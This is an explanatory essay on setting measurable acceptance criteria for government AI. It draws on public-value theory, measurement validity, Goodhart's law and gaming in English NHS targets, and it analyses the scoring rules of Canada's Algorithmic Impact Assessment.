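# Turning public-value goals into testable criteria for government AI

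## From a public goal to a test a system can fail

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen benefit claims, answer taxpayers' questions, write up medical appointments and help officials with paperwork. Ministers and agencies set broad goals for these systems, such as fair treatment, good service and higher productivity. Nobody can check a system against a goal that broad. To decide whether to buy, launch, keep or stop a system, officials need an acceptance criterion, which is a measure with a pass mark and a stated consequence for missing it.

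Turning a public goal into a testable criterion is partly technical work and partly a choice between values, and the two are easily confused. Most of the thinking about how to do it predates the AI systems. It comes from public administration scholars, who debate what government is supposed to produce, and from social scientists, who have long tried to measure things that can't be observed directly.

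### Five steps in an invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a month. Some would lead to overpayments, but staff have time to check only 150 in depth. The office wants a "fair and efficient" tool to choose which claims to check. Getting from that phrase to a decision about the tool takes five steps.

The office first defines the construct, the abstract quality that a measure is meant to capture. "Efficient" could mean finding more overpayments per hour of checking, paying people sooner, or employing fewer staff. "Fair" could mean that different groups run the same risk of a needless check, or that nobody loses a month's rent because of one. If the office chooses overpayments found per hour and equal exposure to needless checks, the test will not measure whether claimants receive too little. People who answer to the public for the service should make this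 choice, preferably with claimants taking part, because otherwise whoever writes the software will make it for them.

The office then chooses a measure. It cannot observe how many claims are wrong, so it uses a measurable proxy, the share of flagged claims in which a caseworker records an error. A misspelt street name then counts as much as an undeclared salary, unless someone writes a rule that treats them differently. Analysts usually write these rules, and few people outside their team read them.

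The cheapest data for the measure are the office's own past investigations, but staff chose which claims to investigate, and a claim that nobody investigated is recorded as correct. If staff used to concentrate on one neighbourhood, errors will seem to concentrate there too. Whoever holds the records often decides which data to use, and relying on past investigations misses the people the office never looked at. Checking a random sample of claims in full costs more but corrects much of this bias. It also gives the office a baseline by measuring the performance of the caseworkers whom the tool would assist or replace.

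Then someone picks a pass mark, say 40 correct flags in every 100. A senior official or a legislature should make that decision, because it determines how many people with correct claims may be checked to find one more overpayment, and statistics can't settle that. The pass mark should be set before the supplier's demonstration, so that it isn't placed just below the tool's score.

The last step is to decide what happens if the tool fails the test. If only 30 in every 100 flags are correct, the office might refuse to pay, switch the tool off, or give the supplier 60 days to improve it. Unless someone has written down the consequence beforehand, the failure is recorded but nobody acts on it, and the work on the other steps is wasted. Whoever decides the consequence needs the power to stop the contract, which the analysts who ran the test rarely have.

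### What the office is supposed to produce

To define a construct, the office needs some account of what a public service is for. The best known comes from Mark Moore, a Harvard scholar of public management, who coined the term "public value" in a 1995 book. Public value is what a public service is meant to achieve for citizens. Moore began from the analogy that public managers should create value for citizens as private managers do for shareholders.

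The analogy is hard to apply when deciding who should judge value. A shop's customers decide what its goods are worth by paying for them, but people at a benefits counter do not pay the full cost of the service and would not choose some of what happens to them there. *Understanding Public Value* (2017), a report by New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet of a roundtable with Moore, includes his point that many encounters with government impose duties and deliver no service. A claimant whom the tool picks for a check is in that position. If the office asked her how satisfied she was, it would learn something about how politely it had treated her but very little about whether the check was worth making.

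Moore (2014), in *Public Value Accounting*, argues that the proper judge of public value is the public acting collectively, through democratic processes that he concedes are quite imperfect. He therefore ranks programme evaluation, which starts from purposes set by a democratic body, above cost–benefit analysis, which adds up what each individual would pay. He also argues that government uses both money and the authority of the state to get results, and that both belong on the cost side of the account. The use of authority deserves particular attention with a screening tool, which may save staff hours while the office sends 90 letters a month demanding bank statements from people who have done nothing wrong. A purely financial account would miss that burden. Moore admits that our ability to measure the use of authority is limited, but counting needless checks is at least a start.

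*Creating Public Value* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2020), a teaching note for city leaders, sets out the parts of public value in a two-by-two matrix of welfare and justice, each for the individual and for the community. In the benefits office, the welfare cells cover a claimant's payment arriving on time and public money going where it should. The justice cells cover a claimant's right not to face a check without reason and the equal treatment of groups. The note also separates outputs, the things an organisation does, from outcomes, the results it does them to achieve. A tool can produce plenty of flags, which are outputs, without improving the outcome, which is correct payments.

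These parts conflict, which Moore attributes to two ways of judging government. People who judge it by results want it to be flexible and responsive, while people who judge it by whether it acts justly want consistent treatment and predictable procedures. If the office retrains its tool every week on the latest patterns of error, it will probably find more overpayments, but two claimants in identical circumstances may be treated differently because one applied before a retraining and the other after. Moore doubts that the two views will ever fully merge, and he doesn't think they need to for the purpose of keeping accounts. His "Public Value Account", developed in *Recognizing Public Value*, has separate entries for achieving the mission, operating fairly and satisfying clients. A buyer has less room to leave the conflict unresolved, because it must decide whether to buy the system.

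### Whether the measure captures the goal

Even when a construct is well chosen, its measure can capture something else. Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure captures its construct, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea to the study of fairness in computer systems. They argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between the construct and the measure, which developers miss because they treat the two as the same.

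Jacobs and Wallach test reliability before validity, checking whether a measure gives the same result at different times when the thing measured has not changed. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next under a model based on changes in pupils' test scores, though teachers do not change that much in a year. Universal Credit, a British benefit, failed in a similar way. The system added up wages over a one-month window, so two monthly pay packets of £1,000, on 30 March and 29 April, could count as £2,000 for one month. The error is related to the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have caught the Universal Credit error by moving the start of the window and seeing whether the answer changed.

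For validity they bring together seven tests. The last column puts each of them to the benefits office.

| Test | What it asks | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Would an experienced caseworker find the flagged claims odd? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Do "errors" include spelling slips and leave out undeclared income? |
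| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Do the flags match what a full check of a random sample turns up? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? | Do the flags follow poor English more closely than they follow error? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Do high-scoring claims lead to more repayments a year later? |
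| Hypothesis validity | Do the results fit well-founded beliefs about the construct? | Do scores rise with irregular earnings, which are harder to report? |
| Consequential validity | What follows from using the results? | Do eligible people stop claiming? |

Their example from American health care fails several of these. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest care needs, and many of their models used the cost of care as the proxy. Cost depends on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had very different costs from white patients with the same past needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients picked for extra help were Black, although known racial gaps in health would suggest the reverse pattern. The model may have predicted cost accurately, so testing its predictions more rigorously would not have exposed the problem.

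Agreement between tools can mislead too. Models that use arrests as a proxy for crime tend to agree, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that this gives a false sense of security. Two fraud tools trained on the same past investigations would agree for the same reason.

They argue that validity is a matter of degree. An acceptance criterion, however, has to come out as pass or fail, so somebody must judge whether the measure is good enough to base a pass mark on, and should record why. Fairness is the hardest case because it is "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes incompatible understandings of it. A dispute over competing fairness formulas, like the one Amsterdam faced in its welfare screening, is therefore a dispute over values.

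Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same thinking to generative AI, systems that produce text, images and similar content. They separate four levels: the background concept (everything people might mean by a word), the systematized concept (an explicit definition tied to observable things), the instruments, and the measurements themselves. Their example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator chooses the groups, lists patterns of language such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and counts how often each occurs. A colleague reading the list may notice that it leaves out common slurs.

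The colleague can notice that without knowing how to program, which is a large part of the reason for keeping the levels separate. Wallach and colleagues argue that when the definition exists only in annotation guidelines and scoring code, people who aren't engineers have little access to the choices in it. They also argue that evaluators must examine validity again in every new context. If the benefits office buys a chatbot, the supplier's test results from an insurance company are weak evidence of how the chatbot will answer people who are behind on their rent.

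Offices that cannot read every answer may want a second model to grade them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to such "judges" and separates random errors, which make repeated scores inconsistent, from systematic errors, which threaten validity. For example, a judge model could give the same letter the same score every time but still make a systematic error by favoring longer letters.

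### Counting right and wrong flags

In the benefits office example, the measure is ready and staff have fully checked one month's claims, including those the tool did not flag. A confusion matrix compares the tool's output with the correct result for each claim. "Positive" here means that the tool flagged the claim, whether or not that is a good outcome.

| | Overpayment | Correct claim | Total |
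|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 true positives | 90 false positives | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool sorted 870 of 1,000 claims correctly, an accuracy of 87%. A tool that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate, because 900 of the claims were correct. Other ratios from the same table are more informative. The tool found 60 of the 100 overpayments. Of its 150 flags, 60 were right, which is 40% and exactly meets the pass mark. The false positive share, meaning people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in their group, is 90 in 1,000, or 9%. Dividing the same 90 people by only the 900 correct claims gives 10%, so a criterion needs a stated denominator.

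The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of claims that are wrong. Suppose the base rate drops from 10% to 2%, while the tool still finds 60% of overpayments and wrongly flags 10% of correct claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it now flags 12 of the 20 overpayments and 98 of the 980 correct claims. Only 11% of its flags are right, so a tool that passed last year now fails badly, even though it hasn't changed.

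Whether 60 overpayments is a good result depends on how many caseworkers would find without the tool. If they chose 150 claims by their own judgement and found 45, the tool would be an improvement, but if they found 75, the office would be paying for a worse service. In ordinary operation, staff check only the claims the tool flags, so they would miss the 40 false negatives. To count these, the office has to keep checking some claims that the tool did not flag.

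### Weighted totals and minimum scores

The office must then combine its measures, and many buyers use a weighted total. Suppose accuracy and cost each count for 40% and fairness for 20%, with every criterion scored out of 100. Supplier A scores 90 for accuracy, 90 for cost and 20 for fairness, for a total of 36 + 36 + 4 = 76. Supplier B scores 70 on every criterion, so its total is 70. Supplier A wins, and would still win by 72 to 70 if its fairness score were zero.

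When a criterion has a minimum score, high scores on other criteria cannot make up for falling below it. A minimum of 50 on fairness would rule out Supplier A, however cheap and accurate its tool is.

A weighted total suits qualities that the office would trade against each other, such as speed and price, while a floor suits those it would refuse to trade, which seem to include much of the justice half of Moore's matrix. But with a floor of 50, a supplier that scores 49 fails and one that scores 51 passes, though the difference may be noise, and suppliers have no reason to go far above 50. Still, an office that gives fairness a weight of 20% lets suppliers make up for less fairness with higher scores elsewhere, even if nobody intended this.

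### When people work to the measure

Once a contract or a job depends on a measure, people change what they do. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018), Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart arrived at it independently.

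Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways in which a proxy fails under pressure into four types.

*Regressional* failure can occur without any bad behaviour. Suppose the measured score is M = G + noise, where G is the true quality. Choosing the highest M then selects for good luck as well as good quality. If quality and luck both follow bell curves of equal width, a supplier who scored 20 points above average in a pilot should be only about 10 points above average in service. An office that tries ten tools on a small sample and buys the winner will usually find it less impressive the following year. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this type of failure as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

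*Extremal* failure occurs when pressure pushes the proxy into a range where it no longer tracks the goal. An office that decides claims in 20 days rather than 40 may be well run, but one that decides every claim within an hour has stopped reading the evidence.

In *causal* failure, the people in charge act on the proxy in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. For example, an agency might notice that its best branches receive few complaints and decide to close its complaints desk. Complaints would then fall without any improvement in service.

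*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own goals. For example, caseworkers whose bonus depends on the share of flags that prove right start recording misspelt street names as errors, so that more flags count as right.

Even innocent errors can do harm, and how much depends on their distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats a score as the sum of the true goal and an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the damage is slight. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality's, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, then among the very top scores a higher score goes with *lower* true quality. An office choosing among hundreds of versions of a tool should therefore distrust one with an exceptionally high score and test it again on new claims.

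### Targets in English hospitals

The fullest evidence on adversarial failure in a public service predates today's AI. From 2001 the English National Health Service (NHS) gave each of its organisations, known as trusts, a star rating that summarised its performance on about 50 kinds of target. The government published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated trusts risked losing their jobs, in a regime nicknamed "targets and terror". *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) studied the regime's effects.

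Reported performance improved a great deal under England's star ratings. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments; by the spring of 2004, 5.3% did. Some ambulance trusts had been reaching only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. After 75% became a key target, the worst trusts reached nearly 70%. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for planned admission to hospital, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

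Bevan and Hood then examined how trusts had met their targets. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and a graph of such times shows a spike of arrivals just inside eight minutes. Nine trusts had altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours, because time in the ambulance did not count toward the target. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

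In the cited studies, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed the figures. Nobody was auditing the data systematically, so this range reflects only what inspectors happened to find and is not an estimate for the whole service. Patients' accounts also suggest gaming. Officially, 96% of emergency patients were through within four hours in 2004/05, but in a survey only 77% reported this. Patients may misremember, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap.

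Like a weighted total, the star rating could hide a failure in one area, so a trust with the top rating could contain a scandalously bad clinical service. One study found no relationship between stars and the quality of adult critical care. Bevan and Hood concluded that no one knew how much of the improvement was genuine.

*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares the change in waits in England with the change in Scotland over the same years, so that trends common to both countries cancel out. It estimates that England's regime cut the number of people waiting over six months by around 20%, and the number waiting a year or more by closer to 60%. The direction of the result was the same in unpublished data as in the published figures. Scotland also had waiting-time targets, but without serious sanctions, so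 the study isolates the effect of adding close monitoring and a consequence to a stated aim.

It is less clear whether the shorter waits harmed patients in other ways. Propper and colleagues could not look for unintended consequences in their data. OHE (2016), the Office of Health Economics, summarises a follow-up study that found no loss of quality in death rates or readmissions. This is somewhat reassuring, but neither measure would capture a patient who goes blind waiting for a follow-up appointment. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, written for a medical journal, Bevan (2009) himself answered no and argued that targets had brought real improvements in care. The King's Fund, a health charity, found that the government had met or made considerable progress on many of its health targets, but not those for reducing health inequalities.

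On this evidence the waits did fall, but the official figures overstated how well the service was doing, and some patients whom no target covered were worse off as a result. Dropping the targets would have given up the shorter waits along with these problems. Bevan and Hood proposed keeping targets and making them harder to game by adding some randomness to the monitoring, auditing the data properly and sending inspectors in person. They expected this to reduce gaming but not end it. The benefits office could do much the same at modest cost by publishing the criterion, keeping the test claims from the supplier, and having someone whose bonus does not depend on the answer reopen a few dozen files each month.

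## Canada's scored impact assessment for automated decisions

Since April 2019, Canada's federal government has had rules for grading automated decision systems by risk. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) before it uses software to make or support decisions about people. The AIA is a questionnaire about the system and its likely effects on those people. The answers add up to a score, which sets the system's impact level from I to IV, and the level determines which safeguards the department must provide. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains both the Directive and the questionnaire. The Secretariat serves the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the federal government's operations.

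The assessment resembles an acceptance criterion in that departments know the measure, the thresholds and the consequences in advance, but no score counts as a fail. A higher score means more work before launch and sign-off from someone more senior. At the highest level, ministers could refuse to sign, but the rules set no standard of accuracy or fairness for them to apply.

Suppose an immigration department has more visa applications than its officers can read promptly. It buys a tool that separates straightforward applications from complicated ones, and wants the tool to approve the straightforward ones without an officer. The tool and its figures are invented, but the rules it must follow are Canada's.

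### Which systems the Directive covers

The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions, all of which a system must meet to fall under the directive. A federal department must use the system. The department must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or significantly changed it since. The system must contribute to an administrative decision, which is one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must replace or assist human judgement. It must also be in production, meaning that its output affects real clients.

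These conditions cover many kinds of system, including simple rules written by staff, machine learning, and tools that only summarise a file for the officer who decides. The Directive would still apply to the immigration department if an officer made the final decision, or if the department called its launch a pilot but included real applicants. Using an older system on a new group of clients also brings it under the Directive, although routine retraining does not. This offers some protection against goal drift, a widening gap between the goal officials approved a system for and what they later use it for.

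Canada does not require an assessment for tools that automate calculations or apply clear criteria from a law or regulation. This exemption is sensible for a rule such as a minimum age of 18. But the Universal Credit error, which counted two monthly pay packets as one month's income, was also in a calculation, and a department could easily regard such a formula as arithmetic that needs no assessment.

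The Directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the Canadian Armed Forces or the Canada Revenue Agency, whose chatbot answers taxpayers' questions. It also excludes national security systems, though the Secretariat encourages departments to comply as far as secrecy allows. A department that can't meet a requirement can ask a government-wide review board for an exception.

### Who signs and what the public sees

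The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for the assessment. Staff complete it at the start of design, when they use the result to identify which safeguards to plan for, and again before launch, when they check their answers against the system they built. The department must publish the second version on the Open Government Portal, in English and French, before the system goes into use.

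After launch, the department must review the assessment on a schedule it chooses, and update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or are at Level III or IV, according to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, updated in May 2026.

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently a system meets its programme's objectives. This publication duty comes closest to a public test of whether the system works, but the Directive sets no target, format or deadline for it. During the consultation that ended in January 2025, more than five years after the Directive took effect, the Secretariat's staff wiki page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision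 Making*, still listed guidance on this duty as "upcoming".

When a department fails to comply with the Directive, the 2023 text allows any measure that the Financial Administration Act permits and the Treasury Board considers appropriate, which gives ministers wide discretion. But no consequence follows automatically when a system performs badly after its owners have completed every required step. The Secretariat's draft revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), omits the section on consequences, perhaps because a separate government-wide framework already deals with compliance.

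### From answers to a level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. An earlier edition of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, with different maximum scores.

| Area | Typical subject | Earlier maximum | Maximum in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served, public scrutiny | 27 | 22 |
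| System | What it does and who built it | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Secrecy, difficulty of explaining results | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | Field, such as health or immigration | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; how long they last | 42 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, possible bias | 44 | 55 |
| **Risk total** | | **126** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted | 2 | 10 |
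| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 44 | 67 |
| **Mitigation total** | | **46** | **77** |

Risk points add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. It then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage. A score of 0 to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75% is Level III (high) and 76 to 100% is Level IV (very high).

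Say the visa tool has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169 and puts it at Level III. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so the department needs 62 mitigation points for the deduction. If it has them, the tool's score falls to 0.85 × 90 = 76.5, or 45%, and the tool moves down to Level II. With 61 points, the department deducts nothing and the tool stays at Level III.

The same step matters only for systems within reach of a boundary. Leaving aside scores so close to one that rounding would settle the matter, these are the raw scores at which the deduction changes the level:

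| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with it |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to 49 | II | I |
| 87 to 99 | III | II |
| 129 to 149 | IV | III |

A system with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III whether its department has 20 mitigation points or all 77, so the score gives that department no reason to do more. A team with 61 points and a raw score of 90 has a strong reason to earn one more point, and it may well choose the cheapest measure over the one that would protect applicants best.

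Mitigation points are also interchangeable. Consultations account for 10 of the 77, so a department that consulted nobody could still reach 62 from the other 67. The earlier form was even more lenient, because consultations were worth only 2 of 46 points. Neither version sets a minimum score for any single area, such as recourse or bias testing. Separate rules in the Directive require some of these measures, including consulting the department's lawyers, but the deduction doesn't depend on following those rules.

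On the risk side, the total measures more than the name "impact level" suggests. A system that received all 52 points for impact, all 8 for the type of decision and none elsewhere would score 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but this one would need another 27 points for such things as secrecy, personal data or a complicated design before it counted as high-impact. A system with no points for data could score at most 114, or 67%, so it could not reach Level IV, whatever its effect on people.

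The score has a content validity problem because it mixes how badly a decision could hurt someone with how hard the system is to build and supervise. The 2023 Directive described the levels only by the decision's effects, how easily they could be reversed and how long they would last. In its 2024 draft, the Secretariat added the context, the technology and the data to those descriptions. That brings the descriptions closer to how the score is calculated, but it doesn't make the score a better guide to harm.

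### Promised measures and unknown answers

The Secretariat also states that implementing the measures a level requires does not change the level. This is consistent with the 15% deduction, which depends on measures that the department reports in the questionnaire. The statement covers the safeguards that the Directive then imposes because of the result. If the visa tool comes out at Level III, for example, an officer has to make the final decisions. Appointing those officers does not lower the tool to Level II, where the department would no longer need them.

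Several mitigation questions cover measures that the Directive requires at every level, such as a way to challenge a decision, tests for bias and monitoring of outcomes. A department therefore earns points towards a lower level by following rules it must follow anyway. It can change its level only by completing a new AIA with updated information. A department with 61 points, for example, could add a measure, complete the form again and get the deduction.

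The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains two versions of the question text. Teams in the design phase answer whether they *will* have an audit trail, while teams about to launch answer whether they *have* one. Planned safeguards therefore count toward the score at the design stage. The second assessment is meant to catch any that were not put in place, but it relies on the same department to report them.

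The Secretariat tells teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team that is unsure whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one, but it can understate risk. Suppose 6 of the visa tool's 90 points come from questions about how long a wrong refusal affects an applicant and whether it can be undone. A team that hadn't looked into either would record 84 points, or 49.7%, and the tool would be at Level II without any mitigation measures.

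Giving unknown answers the highest risk score until someone finds the real answer would be safer, though it might tempt teams to guess. The 2025 question text does have an "unsure" option for a few questions, including whether the training data represent the clients and whether the data contain biases. Teams that choose it must explain why they are unsure, and readers of the published form can at least see those gaps.

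### What a higher level adds

The table follows the Secretariat's 2024 draft. It matches the 2023 Directive on peer review, human decisions and the approvals needed at Levels III and IV.

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
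| Explanation | General account of the system online | Also gives reasons to anyone refused a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system | Same as Level I | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board |

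In the example, one mitigation point determines whether the immigration department's tool is rated Level II or Level III. At Level II, the tool can approve applications by itself, as the department intended, while staff check quality and can override it. At Level III, an officer must make every final decision, and the head of the department must approve the system.

The boundary between Levels I and II also determines whether a system is peer reviewed. Peer reviewers start by checking the department's answers and confirming the system's impact level, but they review only systems that those answers have placed at Level II or above. If a team understates the risks enough to reach Level I, the Directive doesn't require an outside expert to check its answers.

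Testing and monitoring do not appear in the table because their requirements are the same at every level. A department must have processes to test its data and model for unintended bias before launch and to monitor outcomes afterwards. The 2024 draft added accuracy and human rights to these duties. So a Level IV system gets more reviewers, better-trained staff and ministerial approval, but it doesn't have to meet a lower error rate than a Level I system.

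### Questions about results and questions about processes

Some questions in the AIA are about what the system achieves or is likely to achieve. Many more, particularly in the sections on mitigation, are about whether the department has a procedure. These are typical of the 2025 question text:

| Subject | Answer that the department gives |
|---|---|
| Current service standards or targets, and performance against them | Free text |
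| Expected change in that performance | Free text |
| Likely effectiveness in meeting clients' needs | "Slightly", "moderately" or "very", with a description |
| Performance for clients of different ages, races, languages and so on | Whether it tested, whether it found differences, whether they are justified |
| Testing of datasets for bias | Whether it has a documented process, and whether the public can see it |
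| Changes in performance over time | Whether it has monitoring processes |
| Challenges to decisions | Whether it has a recourse process, with details |

Departments do not have to give a numerical pass mark in any answer. The closest requirement is in three questions near the beginning, which cover the programme's indicators or targets, its current performance and the change the department expects. The answer to the second amounts to a baseline, which many buyers of AI never record. For example, if the immigration department aims to decide 80% of applications within 30 days and currently decides 55%, it would record both figures and perhaps add that it expects to reach 75% with the tool.

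The department could also write that it expects "improved timeliness". The form accepts either answer, and neither commits the department to anything. If the tool went live and the figure rose only to 58%, the assessment would contain no rule for deciding whether that was good enough. A speed target also covers only part of the goal, because officers and software can both make decisions quickly but badly.

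The fairness questions are the most demanding because, before launching a system, a department must state whether it has compared the system's performance across groups. Suppose the visa department takes 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, all of which officers have found straightforward. The tool wrongly sends 100 from the first group to the slow queue and 300 from the second. The department must report a difference and answer yes or no to the question "Is the difference in performance justified?" It must also describe the difference and say whether it has dealt with the effects.

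That information is useful to have on record, and it may embarrass the department into fixing the tool. But the people who want to launch the tool also judge whether a gap of 20 percentage points is acceptable, after they have seen it. To create an acceptance criterion, the department would have to commit to a limit beforehand. For example, it could decide to launch only if the gap on a random sample was below 5 points, and to suspend automatic approvals if later samples showed a larger gap. The Directive does not prevent a department from doing this.

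In the mitigation sections, a "yes" can represent very different amounts of protection. One department's documented process for finding bias might involve a full check of several thousand random cases, while another's might be a page of guidance. Both departments would answer "yes" and get the same points, because the score depends on whether the process exists. Departments also have to summarise or link to the process, but its quality matters only if a reviewer or a member of the public reads the summary.

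### What readers can learn from a published assessment

The Open Government Portal holds the detailed results of completed assessments. One, first released in December 2022, covers Veterans Affairs Canada's Mental Health Benefit. Another covers the part of ArriveCAN, the pandemic border app, that recognised proof of vaccination. The Veterans Affairs assessment is available as a document and as structured data, which makes it easier to compare answers between departments.

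For the visa tool, such a record would include the motive for automating (such as reducing a backlog or cutting costs), the clients' needs, the software's role and the final impact level. It would also give the reasons for each impact rating, including how easily the department thinks it could reverse a wrong decision. That is far more than most governments disclose about a system before launching it. An applicant's lawyer could learn that the tool exists, what data it uses and whether the department claims to have tested it on people like her client.

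The same lawyer would have trouble finding out whether the tool works. The department has to provide documentary evidence only "upon request", and the request would come from officials. If the summary of a bias test left out the sample size or each group's error rate, she couldn't recalculate the result. A score of 45% wouldn't help her either, because it is a share of possible risk points, not the tool's error rate or the share of applicants at risk.

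Outside checking therefore depends heavily on peer review. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets a fairly high standard. Reviewers should normally have at least five years' relevant experience and should see the model where possible. If they find errors in the AIA answers, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Their report must confirm the impact level and separate minor problems from major ones, which often call for substantial changes before launch.

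The department chooses its reviewers, checks them for conflicts of interest and may pay them. The reviewers don't have to rerun the department's tests. Their report goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, who considers it together with the project team's response. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons, but it must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system launches. The reviewers cannot stop the system, so their review probably influences the department mainly because published criticism could be awkward for it.

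### Revisions, criticisms and replies

The Secretariat reviews the Directive every two years. The *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* covers the reasons departments gave for automating, the peer review process and the timing of publication, among other issues. The review led to amendments in April 2023 that widened the Directive's scope and strengthened its rules on transparency and quality. The AIA gained questions about reasons for automation and effects on people with disabilities. Existing systems had a year to meet the new requirements.

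In the fourth review, which began in summer 2024, the Secretariat focused more on whether departments were following the rules. One goal in its consultation slides, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), was to "increase and verify" compliance. The draft would require the assistant deputy minister to approve each AIA and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system is fair, effective, transparent and compliant with the Directive. The Secretariat would publish a yearly summary of these reports. Departments would also have to document complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the software, and use that evidence to correct problems.

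The draft also proposed removing the duty to release government-owned source code, along with that duty's exceptions for sensitive material. It proposed ending the option of publishing a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts, which would probably make the review requirement harder to meet as a formality.

The longer questionnaire followed in spring 2025. On its 2026 page, the Secretariat tells departments to approve their assessments as well as review them, and refers to two reporting requirements where the 2023 Directive had one, so it seems to have kept the signed summary after the consultation. The revision also makes old and new scores hard to compare, because the same software could get a different level on each form. Impact fell from 33% of the available risk points to 31%, while questions about the system itself, which used to carry no points,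 now make up 10%.

The changes to the scoring began well before that. *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), a study by the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, describes how the tool's designers had repeatedly revised its criteria, requirements and scoring formula since 2019. The Secretariat's team told the group that the tool was a work in progress. That is a reasonable answer for a form that its makers update as they learn, but it offers little help to anyone trying to tell whether federal systems are getting safer from year to year.

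The most obvious weakness is self-assessment. The department that wants the system answers the questions, and its errors can lower the impact level, which determines how closely others review the system. The Secretariat has responded with peer review, a named official's approval and advice from its own staff. It has also written a guide to completing the AIA to improve the "consistency and quality" of responses, which suggests that some answers had been thin. These measures make careless answers less likely but do less to correct sincere over-optimism, because most reviewers have only the documents that the department gives them.

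Systems missing from the portal are harder to detect than poor answers. The World Privacy Forum names the federal employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the national police among the bodies that have used the AIA. A department that decides its software only performs calculations will not appear on the portal, and readers cannot easily tell it from a department with no automation. A yearly compliance summary would reveal some gaps, but only for systems that departments already recognise as covered by the Directive.

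AIGS Canada, an AI safety organisation, wanted the fourth review to go further. Its submission, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, citing nuclear power and aviation as models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would put the burden of proof on the department, so the immigration department would have to show that its tool was good enough to approve visas before using it that way. Safety cases would suit a Level IV system better than a Level I form-sorter, where the work involved could easily outweigh the benefit. The Secretariat's current advice lets each department decide how often to review its AIAs.

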